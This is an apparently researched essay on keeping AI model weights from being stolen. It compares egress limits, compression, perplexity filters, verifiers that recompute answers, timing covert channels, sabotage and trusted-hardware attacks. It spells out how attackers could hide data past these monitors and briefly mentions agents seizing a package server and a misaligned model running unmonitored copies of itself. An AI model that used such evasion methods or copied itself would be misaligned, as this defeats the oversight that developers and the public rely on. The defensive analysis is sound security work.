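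Greenblatt hoped for 0.1 bits per token. In a small experiment for the same proposal, Fabien Roger trained small models to imitate larger ones and got below one bit per token, but reaching 0.1 looked unlikely without further measures. One such measure would be to train the strong model to write shorter answers that are easier for the weak model to predict.

Customers expect to see an answer appear as the model writes it, so the zone has to send it in many small pieces. Ten tokens at 0.1 bits each take up one bit, while the address information on an ordinary internet message takes up hundreds. To reduce this overhead, Greenblatt suggests using a purpose-built protocol to send pieces of about 128 answers together under one short label.

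A model's reasoning, which is often much longer than its answer, can stay inside the protected zone. If the model writes several answers and picks the best, only that one has to leave. Greenblatt would also give researchers a separate building next to the zone, with its own limit on data sent to the outside world, so that large experiments don't count against the allowance for customers.

In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) measured how well real chatbot conversations compress. With Mistral-7B, a small open model, as the predictor, the compressed text was 18% of the size of the original tokens. Adding small adapters trained on particular topics reduced this to 9%, or about 1.4 bits per token. Choosing the adapter automatically from the customer's question gave 10%.

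Asking the model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible saved more. On competition mathematics, the rewritten and compressed answers were 3–4% of their original size. Brief answers kept their accuracy in these tests, but a customer who wants a clear explanation or a finished document may not accept a summary.

The table shows what these ratios would mean for a facility that sends one terabyte of answers a day, with a limit set at exactly the compressed size. The times are for an attacker who can use the whole limit.

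| Treatment of the answers | Limit per day | Time to steal 2 TB | Time to steal 144 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 TB | 2 days | 3.5 hours |
| Small model as predictor | 180 GB | 11 days | 19 hours |
| Predictor with topic adapters | 90 GB | 22 days | 1.6 days |
| Brief rewriting as well | 34 GB | 59 days | 4.2 days |

The attacker's compression offsets much of the benefit of the defender's. If a company compressed its answers to 9% of their original size and the attacker compressed two terabytes to 144 gigabytes, the company would be slightly worse off than if neither had compressed anything.

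The compressor does not have to be trusted, because an attacker who takes it over can send weights in place of answers but cannot exceed the limit. Output compression does little against the fake customers in Brown and colleagues' example. Their answers, which carry hidden data, would compress badly, but they make up only 0.2% of the traffic, so they would barely add to the total and the 188 days would stay about the same.

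Arithmetic coding also fails if the two copies of the small model produce even slightly different probabilities. Different chips, or different numbers of requests processed together, can change how the probabilities are rounded, and one mismatch can corrupt the rest of the answer. Operators can use identical hardware and software on both sides, or restart the encoding at intervals so that an error spoils only one block. Rinberg and colleagues still regard reliable compression across different machines as an open problem.

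### Ten yes-or-no answers

The same paper proposes a far more extreme method, modelled on the game Twenty Questions. A small model outside the protected zone attempts the customer's problem, then asks ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution. The large model inside answers them, and the small model revises its work. Only the ten answers have to leave the zone, at one bit each, which is between 0.06% and 0.4% of the size of a full answer. The questions don't have to cross the boundary, because a copy of the small model can run inside the zone and generate them there.

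Rinberg and colleagues tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the small model and Claude Opus 4.5 as the large one. With the method, Haiku solved 23–72% of the problems that it had previously failed and Opus had solved on the easier benchmarks, and 7–38% on the harder ones. The 72% comes from a set of only 12 problems.

Haiku achieved much of the improvement without Opus. It rescued 19% of the school mathematics problems when it answered its own questions, compared with 23% when Opus answered them. On programming, the figures were 36% and 38%. Opus also had the correct solution when it answered the questions, which it would not have with real customers.

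The more serious obstacle is reliability. Haiku sometimes checked every step of an approach that was wrong from the start, or asked about minor details of a program instead of its bug. Asking 100 questions instead of ten hardly helped. The paper therefore proposes that the large model send a brief rewrite if the ten answers are not enough, and the full compressed text if that also fails.

These failures would account for almost all of the traffic. If the questions worked for 30% of the difficult problems and the other 70% needed full text, compressed to 9% of its original size, the average would be about 6.4%, so the limit could fall by less than a third compared with ordinary compression. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that the method could delay the theft of a one-terabyte model by 250 days if it worked every time, but says it is not ready for production.

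A company may be able to use a very low limit sooner if it applies the limit only to its most capable model. That model would give only short answers to a weaker model, which would write the text that customers see. This would help only if theft of the weaker model would be much less dangerous.

### How much text leaves a data centre

All these calculations require a figure for legitimate traffic, and companies do not publish how much text leaves each building. Greenblatt argued in 2024 that the total might stay manageable for a lab's best model. A company that spent far more on running a model than on training it would usually do better to train a stronger one, so the amount of text a model produces should be somewhat related to the model's size.

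Greenblatt's example was a future GPT-6 with 100 terabytes of weights that wrote a short book for every person on Earth. At 0.1 bits per token, the books would total ten terabytes, a tenth of the size of the model. At the 1.4 bits per token that Rinberg and colleagues measured, the same books would total about 140 terabytes, which is 70 times the size of a two-terabyte model.

Rinberg estimated in the post that OpenAI produced about one terabyte of text a day, roughly the size of a frontier model. Rinberg started from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models and was handling about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025, then took half of these as output and assumed that OpenAI produced four times as much. However, the post mistakenly gives the size of a trillion tokens as 500 gigabytes, when at two bytes each they take up two terabytes. Correcting this raises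 the estimate for OpenAI to four terabytes a day.

A reader made a separate estimate from Google's figure of about a quadrillion tokens processed in July 2025. If a tenth of those were output and ten data centres shared the work, each would have sent about 700 gigabytes a day. The reader expected traffic to have grown 16-fold over the next eight months, and estimated that each data centre would send one to ten terabytes a day and that models would be one to ten terabytes in size. Rinberg largely agreed.

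Google's traffic has grown more slowly than that. eWeek's *Google I/O 2026* (2026) reports more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, about three times the July figure. On the reader's assumptions, this comes to about two terabytes per data centre per day. Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) reports that by October developers were using nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through Google's API, up 40% in three months. The figure in May was about 19 billion. If the rest of Google's traffic has grown at the same pace since May, each of the ten data centres would now send about 3.5 terabytes a day.

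The weakest assumption is that a tenth of the tokens are output. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that the company's traffic rose from 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 to 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026, while automated agents' share of it grew from 19% to 79%. Agents re-read their earlier work dozens or hundreds of times, and each reading counts as input, so the output share could be well below a tenth. At 1%, the estimate for a Google data centre would fall to 350 gigabytes a day. Output also includes reasoning that could stay inside the data centre, and text from small models whose weights matter less.

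A range of 0.3 to 4 terabytes a day therefore seems reasonable for a large data centre that serves customers. The same theft could take hours at the top of this range and days at the bottom, so a company should measure its own traffic before it chooses a limit.

### What the limit has to achieve

The right limit also depends on which of Rinberg's three speeds of theft the company wants to prevent. The table shows the most data an attacker could be allowed to send per day for each goal.

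| Goal | Minimum time | Allowance for a 2 TB file | Allowance for a 144 GB file |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft before staff can react | 1 day | 2 TB | 144 GB |
| Enough time for an investigation | 30 days | 67 GB | 4.8 GB |
| The model is outdated before the theft ends | 2 years | 2.7 GB | 0.2 GB |

Against **fast theft**, the limit has to work without human help for as long as staff actually need to notice an intruder and disconnect the cluster. One day may be too little. At OpenAI, the agents took over the package server in June 2026, and staff discovered it eight days later. To make stealing a 144-gigabyte file take more than eight days, a limit would have to keep the thief below 18 gigabytes a day.

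For **intermediate theft**, the right limit depends on how likely staff are to notice the theft. If they have a 10% chance of noticing it each day, the theft must take 28 days to reduce the attacker's chance of success to about 5%. With a 1% chance, it must take 298 days. Raising the daily chance of detection from 1% to 10% therefore allows a limit about ten times higher at the same risk, which may be cheaper than cutting traffic by 90%.

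For slow theft, Rinberg expects monitoring, rather than the egress limit, to delay a thief for the two years. The stolen model would then be outdated, which reduces the commercial loss more than the safety risk. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon in 2026, a stolen copy could still do so in 2028.

A busy inference site can hardly reach even the first goal with an egress limit alone. If it sends 3.5 terabytes of answers a day, compressed to 9% of their original size, the limit would have to be at least 315 gigabytes a day, and an attacker could send out a 144-gigabyte file in 11 hours. The company would also need quotas for individual hosts or checks on the content of the answers, to reduce the share of the limit that an attacker can use.

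A training cluster that serves no customers might need to send out only five gigabytes of logs and results a day. With that limit, the same file would take 29 days to send out, even if the attacker controlled every host and used the entire allowance. A company that trains and serves its models in the same protected zone loses this advantage, because the limit must also allow for the answers sent to customers.

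## Checking the content of what leaves

Checking the content of outgoing data can reduce how much of an egress limit a thief can use, but the check is unreliable if the machine running it is compromised.

### Permitted destinations and formats

The simplest control is a firewall that lets a host reach only a list of permitted destinations, such as a storage service and a package server. This stops a program from sending data straight to the attacker's server. But a permitted service usually has many customers. If the list includes a cloud storage service, an intruder can upload the weights to their own account there, unless the firewall also checks which account receives them. Code repositories and messaging services have the same weakness. Even an address lookup can carry data, because a host can query a permitted name server for a long, made-up name that contains the data, under a domain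 that the attacker owns.

An inference server only has to send text in reply to requests, so its output can be restricted more tightly than that of most machines. In their 2025 paper on verifying inference, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues block any outgoing message that doesn't match an incoming request, so a thief has to pose as a customer to receive the data. The gateway can also reject anything that is not a valid sequence of tokens. Requiring valid tokens hardly slows the theft, though, because models have vocabularies of 100,000 tokens or more, and each token can carry about two bytes of weights if the text doesn't have to make sense.

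Many companies also scan outgoing data for passwords, keys and confidential documents. Attackers can evade these scanners by encrypting the data or hiding it in an ordinary message. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a stricter design for AI agents. The design first removes features that readers would not notice, such as invisible characters and Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones. Later, another model follows a fixed instruction to rephrase the message, which discards the attacker's choice of words.

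The design was tested against fifteen ways of hiding data in text, images and sound, and only one, the average brightness of images, could still carry some data. Metere chose the fifteen, so a new method might carry more. Rephrasing would spoil a computer program or a contract that the customer needs word for word. If the rephrasing model is unavailable, the message goes out without being rephrased, so an attacker who can crash the model can skip the rephrasing.

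Metere assumes that the attacker has misled the agent, for example through a hostile web page, but does not control the machine that runs the checks. An intruder with administrator rights on that machine could switch them off. If some hosts may be compromised, the checks have to run somewhere else, such as at the boundary.

### Blocking improbable text

*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) proposes using a small language model to measure the perplexity of all outgoing text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. If the model gives every token in a message a probability of one in eight, the perplexity is eight. Ordinary answers have low perplexity, but weights written out as tokens are gibberish and have very high perplexity, so the filter blocks or flags them.

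The filter could check answers after they were sent, which would avoid delaying them, but it could then only raise an alarm. Even a filter that made many mistakes could slow the theft of model weights. Karvonen calculated that if 100 megabytes of flagged text still left each day, stealing two terabytes of weights would take 20,000 days.

That calculation assumes that only flagged text can carry weights, which Greenblatt disputed in the comments on Karvonen's post. A model often has several reasonable next words, and an attacker who controls the choice can write "big" for a 0 and "large" for a 1. The filter passes both words because both are probable. Greenblatt added that text predictable enough to pass the filter is also easy to compress, so the company should compress it and cap the total.

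Greenblatt gave two reasons for preferring compression. A cap on the number of bits is easier to enforce physically, and compression can also remove some of the model's random choices. Let P be the strong model's predictions and Q those of the weak model used for compression. Sending a token with ordinary arithmetic coding costs on average

H(P) + D(P‖Q) bits,

where H(P) measures the randomness in the strong model's choice and D(P‖Q) measures how far the two models disagree. If both models consider "big" and "large" equally likely, D is zero but the choice still costs one bit. The customer doesn't mind which word appears, so the two sides could settle it with random numbers that they already share, and send nothing. In theory, only D then has to leave the building. A filter has to leave room for H as well.

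Karvonen answered that the filter works best when the attacker has only "limited access to some machines" and the outgoing connection is easier to secure than everything inside. The filter could also run just before the compressor, so a company could use both. Even an attacker with a copy of the filter's model would have to spread the data more thinly to keep the text natural, though Karvonen had no figures for how much more thinly.

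In the cluster with 800 inference servers, a single compromised host could use the 400 gigabytes of spare capacity a day to steal two terabytes of weights in roughly five days. If ordinary answers compress to 9% of their size, or 1.4 bits per token, 400 gigabytes of natural-looking text could carry about 36 gigabytes of weights past the filter each day, and the theft would take about 56 days. It would take just as long if the answers were compressed and the cap lowered in proportion, because the spare capacity would fall to 36 gigabytes a day.

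Greenblatt is therefore right that compression can replace the filter, and it requires only a trusted byte counter instead of a trusted language model. Using both would not multiply the delay, because text that hides 36 gigabytes of weights cannot be compressed to less than 36 gigabytes.

Karvonen is right that the filter is more useful against a small compromise, for a reason the 56-day figure doesn't account for. To hide 36 gigabytes a day in natural text, a single host would have to send 2.3 million tokens a second. Hosts in this cluster normally send about 4,300, so anyone comparing them would notice. An attacker who controlled all 800 hosts could divide the work so that each sent only about 2,900 extra tokens a second, which could be mistaken for ordinary heavy use.

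### Recomputing the answers

The attack Greenblatt described depends on being able to choose between natural words, and the method of Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues removes most of that choice.

A language model gives every possible next token a score. One common sampling method adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from the seed, so anyone with the same model, text and seed can repeat the draw. For a given model and text, the seed determines whether an honest server outputs "big" or "large".

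The gateway records every request, its answer, the seed and the model version. A separate verification server picks some of these records at random and runs each request and answer through its own trusted copy of the model in a single pass, which gives the token scores at every position. It then uses the seed to repeat each draw and compares the result with the token the customer received. Each comparison starts from the text the customer saw, so one mismatch does not affect the later ones. Checking an answer this way is at least three times as fast as generating it.

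Some tokens from an honest server still fail to match, because of the same small rounding differences that can disrupt arithmetic coding. Rinberg and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched when they repeated the draws, and most of the mismatches were near-ties. If the winning total was 10.00, rounding is a plausible explanation for the server sending a token with 9.99, but not one with 6.00.

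The verifier therefore estimates how likely rounding errors were to produce each token, and labels the token safe if that likelihood is above a threshold. But for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, about 0.1% of honest tokens got the worst possible score. So the verifier also checks how highly the model ranked each token before adding the random numbers. A token below the threshold counts as "suspicious" if it was among the model's top few choices, and "dangerous" if it ranked lower.

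These labels can be used to limit how much data an attacker can hide, without guessing the attacker's method. At a position where the verifier would accept n different tokens, the attacker can hide at most log₂(n) bits, which is zero for one token and one bit for two. If 92 positions out of 100 had one acceptable token and eight had two, the attacker could hide at most eight bits in 100 tokens, or 0.5% of the about 1,600 bits that freely chosen tokens could carry.

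Rinberg and colleagues tested two Llama and two Qwen models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, less than 0.5% of the channel remained usable, which slows theft more than 200-fold. The verifier wrongly labelled about 0.01% of honest tokens as dangerous. Prompts of up to 12,000 tokens made the results slightly worse. Frontier models are far larger than these. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, can also magnify small rounding errors.

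The 200-fold slowdown is relative to a thief who can send gibberish. For a company that already filters or compresses its answers, the further slowdown would be about 18-fold. The table applies the three limits to a site that sends one terabyte of text a day.

| What the thief can send | Hidden data per token | Hidden data per day | Time to send 144 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid tokens | 16 bits | 1 TB | 3.5 hours |
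| Natural-looking text | 1.4 bits | 90 GB | 1.6 days |
| Answers that pass recomputation | 0.08 bits | 5 GB | 29 days |

These times assume that the thief's accomplices receive every answer. If they receive only 0.2% of the text, as in Brown and colleagues' example, the 29 days become about 39 years. The limit holds even if the attacker controls every inference server, because the verifier doesn't rely on any of them.

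A thief could ignore the limit and hope that nobody checks the answers that contain weights. An answer of 1,000 tokens can carry about two kilobytes, so sending a 144-gigabyte file would take about 70 million answers. A verifier that checked one answer in 10,000 would check about 7,000 of them. A stolen key could fit in a single answer, which the same verifier would have only a one in 10,000 chance of checking.

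Checking a sample of answers takes little computing power. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that one verification chip could cover about 200,000 inference chips. But checking a sample reveals theft only after the data has left. To stop hidden data from leaving, the company would have to check every answer before sending it, which might add 10–30% to the computing power needed and delay every reply.

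### When to raise the alarm

Rinberg and colleagues let each company decide how many strange tokens should trigger an investigation. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested the simplest rule, an alarm at the first dangerous token, on four models. (Warr, who works at Anthropic, is an author of both papers.) Almost every run of 250 honest answers set off a false alarm. This would be expected at an error rate of 0.01%, because 250 answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B contain about 70,000 tokens, of which the verifier would wrongly flag about seven.

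The rule also missed one attack on all four models. The attacker did not know the seed and hid data by choosing among the model's top candidates, so the verifier labelled the mismatches suspicious but never dangerous. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, this attack could carry about 0.12 bits per token, which is more than a limit of 0.5% allows. The limit therefore seems to hold only if the company also reacts to an unusual number of suspicious tokens.

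Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues propose a test that combines evidence from many answers. It checks whether each answer contains a mismatch at a position where the correct token had won by a clear margin, because rounding errors seldom cause such mismatches. A running score starts at 1 and rises when answers with these mismatches become more common than in trusted traffic. The steps are sized so that honest traffic does not raise the score on average. With honest traffic, the score therefore has at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching the alarm threshold of 200, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing another 0.5% for errors in measuring the trusted traffic, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. This guarantee no longer holds if customers begin to ask different kinds of questions or engineers change the software, so the company then has to measure honest traffic again.

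The test caught the missed attack in every simulated run, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. An attacker who knows the seed can do better by changing tokens only at near-ties. On Qwen3-32B, the test always caught this attacker when they leaked 0.026 bits per token. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, where honest mismatches are three times as common, it never caught them within 250 answers at 0.030 bits per token. At the site in the table, that rate would leak up to 1.9 gigabytes a day, enough to steal the 144-gigabyte file in 76 days. A real verifier would see far more than 250 answers, but nobody has tested whether that would be enough to catch the attacker.

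To decode the message, the accomplices in these experiments also needed the model's probabilities for the top candidate tokens. Some companies' APIs provide these probabilities, but Anthropic's main interface does not. Withholding them would force a thief to use a slower code that works from the text alone.

### What the checker shares with the servers

If an intruder alters the software that picks tokens and the operator installs the altered version on the verification server, the verifier will repeat the intruder's choices and report a perfect match. Tampering with the official copy of the model would have the same effect. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) trained five open models to take a 32-bit secret from the user's request and hide it in a natural-looking answer. A verifier that loaded the altered model would reproduce each of those answers. Eight answers could carry a 32-byte key, but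 two terabytes of data would take 500 billion.

Shared administrator accounts are just as dangerous. If an attacker takes over the inference servers through an account that also has access to the verifier, the logs or the machine that picks the sample, the check will probably fail in the same incident.

Rinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to keep the verifier separate. It could run an older version of the software, from before the intrusion, or work inside a trusted execution environment. Independent teams could run several verifiers. Each verifier needs a copy of the weights, which makes it another target for theft, but it needs to send very little. If a limiter restricted it to a one-byte verdict on each of a million answers a day, sending out a 144-gigabyte file would take nearly 400 years.

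However, using an independent verifier makes the check less precise. If its chips and software differ from the servers', more results will mismatch even without tampering, and an attacker can hide data among those mismatches. Identical equipment reduces the mismatches but can share a flaw with the servers. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated software that gives the same result every time on the same hardware, using about 60% more computing. This would remove nearly all the room for hidden data, but checking whether a server had departed from the correct answer would still require the verifier.

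Some ways of speeding up a model also make its output harder to verify. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough, so the verifier has to tolerate more alternatives unless it also recomputes the small model's work. The logs are also worth stealing, because they contain customers' conversations.

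### Timing and other covert channels

A server can send a correct answer and still pass on a message through the timing of each part. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the more general confinement problem, which is how to let a program use private data while making sure that it passes nothing to anyone else. For example, a program could alternate between heavy and light use of a shared computer, and another program could read the pattern from changes in its own speed. Lampson called such routes covert channels, which are, in a phrase Metere quotes, "not intended for information transfer at all".

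AI services make it convenient to hide data in timing because they usually show an answer while the model is still writing it. *Mirage* (2026) explains that the customer can see the wait for the first token and the gap before each later one. A compromised server could lengthen some gaps, and an accomplice could read long and short gaps as ones and zeros. Recomputing a 1,000-token answer to check it still leaves room for about 80 hidden bits. If the accomplice could read one gap in ten, timing would add another 100 bits. A company that recomputes answers but ignores timing may therefore let out more than twice as much hidden data as it expects.

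Current measurements mostly concern outsiders who watch without help from the server. The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) describes attacks that use response times to find out whether a service has recently handled a similar request, and others that infer the length of each token from the size of encrypted packets. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that an observer can identify users' queries with more than 90% accuracy from packet sizes and the breaks between rounds of speculative decoding. These results show that small differences in timing and packet size remain detectable across a network, and a server that cooperates with the listener can make them larger. The results do not measure how fast such a server could send information deliberately.

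Random delays make the timing signal harder to read, and Metere recommends them as a low-overhead measure that is always on. The attacker can still repeat each bit until it gets through. Sending at a fixed pace is a stronger defence, but the gateway must set the pace because a compromised inference server would not keep to it. Even then, an accomplice who is a customer could notice when the server had no new text ready. To prevent this, the gateway would have to hold the complete answer and release it at one of a few fixed times. With 16 possible times, the timing could carry at most four bits per answer.

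A server can also signal by failing to answer requests. If 1% of requests fail, the pattern of failures can carry about 0.08 bits per request, so leaking a 32-byte key would take about 3,200 requests. This makes the method quite practical for stealing keys, though far too slow for stealing weights. The gateway could retry failed requests on another server, but this would disrupt the signal only if the attacker did not also control that server.

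Holding back each answer until all of it can be checked would annoy people who like to read along as the model writes. Automated agents now account for most of the traffic on OpenRouter, and they often need the whole answer before they can act on it, so a company could start by holding back only the answers sent to agents.

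## Harms that an egress limit does not stop

Even a gateway that rechecks every answer can let out a few hidden bits at a time, and these could eventually add up to a 32-byte key, which is only 256 bits long. Other attackers want to use, corrupt or destroy the model, and may not need to send anything out. Operators have to deal with these threats on the hosts and accelerators.

### Secrets that fit through the limit

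A fine-tuning adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how an existing model behaves. If a company trains one on its private records and runs it with a model that anyone can download, the adapter is the only part worth stealing. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* gives the typical size of an adapter as 10 to 200 megabytes. With an egress limit of one gigabyte a day, a thief could send out a 100-megabyte adapter in 2.4 hours.

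Rinberg based that limit on a rough count of the text that models and coding agents sent to about 20 AI safety researchers, which was five gigabytes a week, or 0.7 gigabytes a day. At that rate, a 10-megabyte adapter would take about 20 minutes to leave and a 200-megabyte one about seven hours. If the company compressed a gigabyte of daily text to 9% of its size and lowered the limit to match, the 100-megabyte adapter could still leave in just over a day.

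The table compares the adapter with other secrets, whose sizes are only illustrative.

| Secret | Size | Time at 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic key | 32 bytes | 0.003 seconds |
| Description of a new training method | 5 kilobytes | 0.4 seconds |
| Training code, compressed | 10 megabytes | 14 minutes |
| Fine-tuning adapter | 100 megabytes | 2.4 hours |
| A million customer conversations, compressed | 1 gigabyte | 1 day |

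To delay a 32-byte key for a year, the operator would have to let out less than one bit a day.

An attacker who controls one host can steal any key that host can read, and controlling 39 more hosts with the same key adds nothing. One host can also be enough to steal research ideas and training code, because they usually sit in shared storage or a code repository that many machines can open. Customer data is more spread out. Suppose a gateway distributes requests at random over 100 groups of eight inference servers. An attacker who can read everything that one group receives sees about 1% of all requests. A customer who sends ten requests a day has a 95% chance of sending at least one through that group within a month, but the attacker would need access to most of the groups to read most of that customer's requests.

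*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, allows a company to keep encrypted weights in less secure places, such as ordinary cloud storage. If an attacker can copy the file from there, the egress limit around the inference servers no longer protects the weights, because only the small key has to get past it. The attacker can also keep the file for years and wait for the key to leak or for someone to break the encryption. It is safer to keep encrypted copies behind the limit too. A thief would then have to send out the full two terabytes, because encrypted data hardly compresses.

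The usual way to protect keys is with a hardware security module, a device that signs or decrypts data on request but never releases the key. An intruder on a connected host can still use the key, but only until staff remove the intruder.

Research secrets are harder to isolate because researchers have to work with them. In the SL5 draft, most experiments run outside the weight enclaves, so the hardware limit around each enclave does not cover their code, which depends on the ban on outside connections instead. Thiergart and colleagues also make the choice of building rules depend on whether the company wants to protect only weights and keys or also prevent sabotage and the theft of research ideas.

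### Using the model inside the facility

The cluster of 800 inference servers produces 600 gigabytes of ordinary answers a day, or about 300 billion tokens, so each group of eight servers produces about three billion. An attacker who controlled one group and diverted a tenth of its work would have 300 million tokens a day from the company's best model, with the filters off. Most of these tokens could be reasoning that never leaves the building. For example, the model might spend a week looking for flaws in a bank's software, and the attacker would only have to send out a few pages describing them.

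The amount of work an attacker can steal grows roughly in proportion to the number of complete groups they control. But if the inference servers accept requests from any machine on the internal network, the attacker needs only one host of any kind, and a stolen access credential may work without a host.

Theft of computing power could become more serious as AI takes over more research. Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of a frontier model to come increasingly from research inside the lab and less from serving customers. An intruder who diverted computing power would then take research capacity from the lab. A misaligned model could do the same by starting copies of itself that nobody monitors.

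Operators can look for diverted work by comparing the work their accelerators do with the requests the gateway admitted. Compromised hosts can report false figures, so power meters on the racks are a better source. The meters have to cover small groups of machines. If a group does 1% of the cluster's work, diverting a tenth of that would affect only 0.1% of the cluster's total, far less than the normal variation in demand.

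### Sabotage

An attacker who alters answers can reach more customers by compromising more groups of servers. If the model is split over eight servers, the one with the last part normally picks the words, so an attacker who controls it can rewrite all the group's answers. Forty well-chosen servers, 5% of the machines, could therefore affect 40% of customers' requests. The attacker could, for example, add a security flaw to the programs that the model writes. Recomputing a sample of answers on a separate verifier would catch altered answers as well as hidden data.

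One compromised training host can affect the whole model, because each training step combines changes from all the hosts. It can also stop the run, because hosts wait for one another at every step and a crash in one halts the rest. If restarting from the last saved copy takes 20 minutes and the attacker causes a crash every hour, the company loses a third of its training time until it finds the cause. With 40 hosts, the attacker could crash a different one each time, which would look more like ordinary hardware trouble.

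An intruder's ability to delete data depends mostly on credentials. An intruder on 700 hosts could not destroy every saved copy of a model without permission to erase the storage system, but a single host with that permission would be enough. Backups that no networked machine can overwrite limit the loss to the work done since the last backup.

Some sabotage requires no compromised hosts. An attacker can publish web pages or code that a lab will later collect as training data. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping all outside data in a physically separate area until automated tools have screened it, with people reviewing whatever the tools flag. The lab would also record which version of each tool screened which data, so that it could rescreen the data when the tools improved. They concede in the draft that the best available tools are inadequate against sophisticated attackers.

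Companies also have a weaker incentive to prevent sabotage than theft. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal by Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's study, gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden behaviour in a model for use in a war. The company's profits would not suffer in peacetime, so it has less reason to pay for protection than the country does. This reasoning seems right for hidden behaviour, but not for ruined training runs, which would cost the company money immediately.

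### Running a model on a host that cannot read it

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how to run a model in a trusted execution environment. They assume that the attacker controls everything outside it, including the host's operating system and the network. Their basic design keeps the weights encrypted until they are inside:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and stores the file. A separate key server holds the key.
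2. Engineers write and check a small program that can load and run a model. They give the key server the program's hash, which changes if anyone alters the program.
3. The host starts the program in the trusted execution environment. The hardware encrypts the program's memory, blocks debugging tools and calculates hashes of the software as it loads.
4. The program creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt data with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the hashes and the public key.
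5. The key server checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that the hashes match the approved program. It then encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
6. The program decrypts the key and uses it to decrypt the weights. The host passed on every message but saw the key and the weights only in encrypted form.

The weights still have to reach the accelerators, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia extends the protection to those chips. The accelerator starts in a protected mode, and the hardware encrypts its links to the processor and to other accelerators. The owner checks one attestation from the processor and another from the accelerator. The accelerator releases its session keys only after the checks succeed.

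The same arrangement can protect customers. A customer's device can check the attestation and encrypt its request with the program's public key, so that even the gateway cannot read it. The program could also accept only requests signed by an approved customer or gateway, which would stop an intruder on the host from running the model at will. If the intruder removed this check, the program's hash would change and the key server would not release the key, but the intruder could still switch the program off.

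The design moves the risk to other components. Someone who takes over the owner's cloud account may be able to edit the key server's rules and grant themselves the key. RAND's two highest levels avoid this by requiring the key to stay inside a trusted execution environment. An attacker on the machines that build the loading program can add a flaw before anyone calculates the hash. An old version of the program with a known flaw is dangerous as long as the key server accepts it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the key server for especially risky models could stay offline except when an inference server needs to load the weights.

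Attestation also does not prove where a machine is or who owns it. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes an attack in which a customer checks a genuine server but ends up encrypting data for a compromised one. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden examined seven ways of tying an attestation to a specific connection, and none prevented the attack. The attack affected real services, including Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages with AI.

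### What current accelerators lack

Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the trusted execution environment in the host's processor to keep the host out of the accelerator's memory and to check which code may run. An attacker who breaks the processor's protection can therefore get past the accelerator's too. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to control both memory access and which code may run. The accelerator would block the host's access to a region of memory before decrypting anything there, and restore access only after encrypting the results.

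Physical attacks are another gap, and commercial makers exclude them from their threat models. The draft calls for protection wherever data is unencrypted, including in the accelerator's memory and arithmetic units. For example, a chip might erase its data when it detects tampering.

Signed code leaves another gap because an attacker may be able to combine permitted operations. Suppose one approved operation copies a block of memory and another returns a block of memory as an answer. A hostile host could run one after the other to copy the weights and return them in an answer.

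One possible remedy is for the accelerator to check the whole sequence of operations. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, does this and also removes the host's processor from the trusted components. Engineers could instead merge many small operations into a few large ones and check that these cannot leak data in any combination. That would not require the chipmaker's help but would make the software harder to write. New hardware features take years to develop, and the draft lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time.

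### Attacks on the hardware for under $1,000

In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that physical attacks on trusted execution environments are much cheaper than many operators had assumed. Most of these attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a server's processor and one of its memory modules. WireTap and Battering RAM, both from 2025, worked on servers with older DDR4 memory. In October 2025, TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5, the type in current servers.

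*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes building the equipment for the attack from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. An earlier estimate for such a setup was about $170,000. The attack works because server processors encrypt memory predictably. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes until the encryption key changes (*TEE Anchor*, 2026). An attacker who records the encrypted forms of known values can recognise those values when they appear again.

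Chuang and colleagues used this to extract the key an Intel processor uses to prove that it is genuine. They could then sign false attestations for programs that had no protection. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from one computer as if it came from another, which let them pass Nvidia's check while running unprotected.

If a company's key server accepts any genuine Intel processor, an attacker can buy one, physically extract its attestation key at home, and use a compromised host in the data centre to request the key to the weights. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only specific processors that the owner knows are in a secure building.

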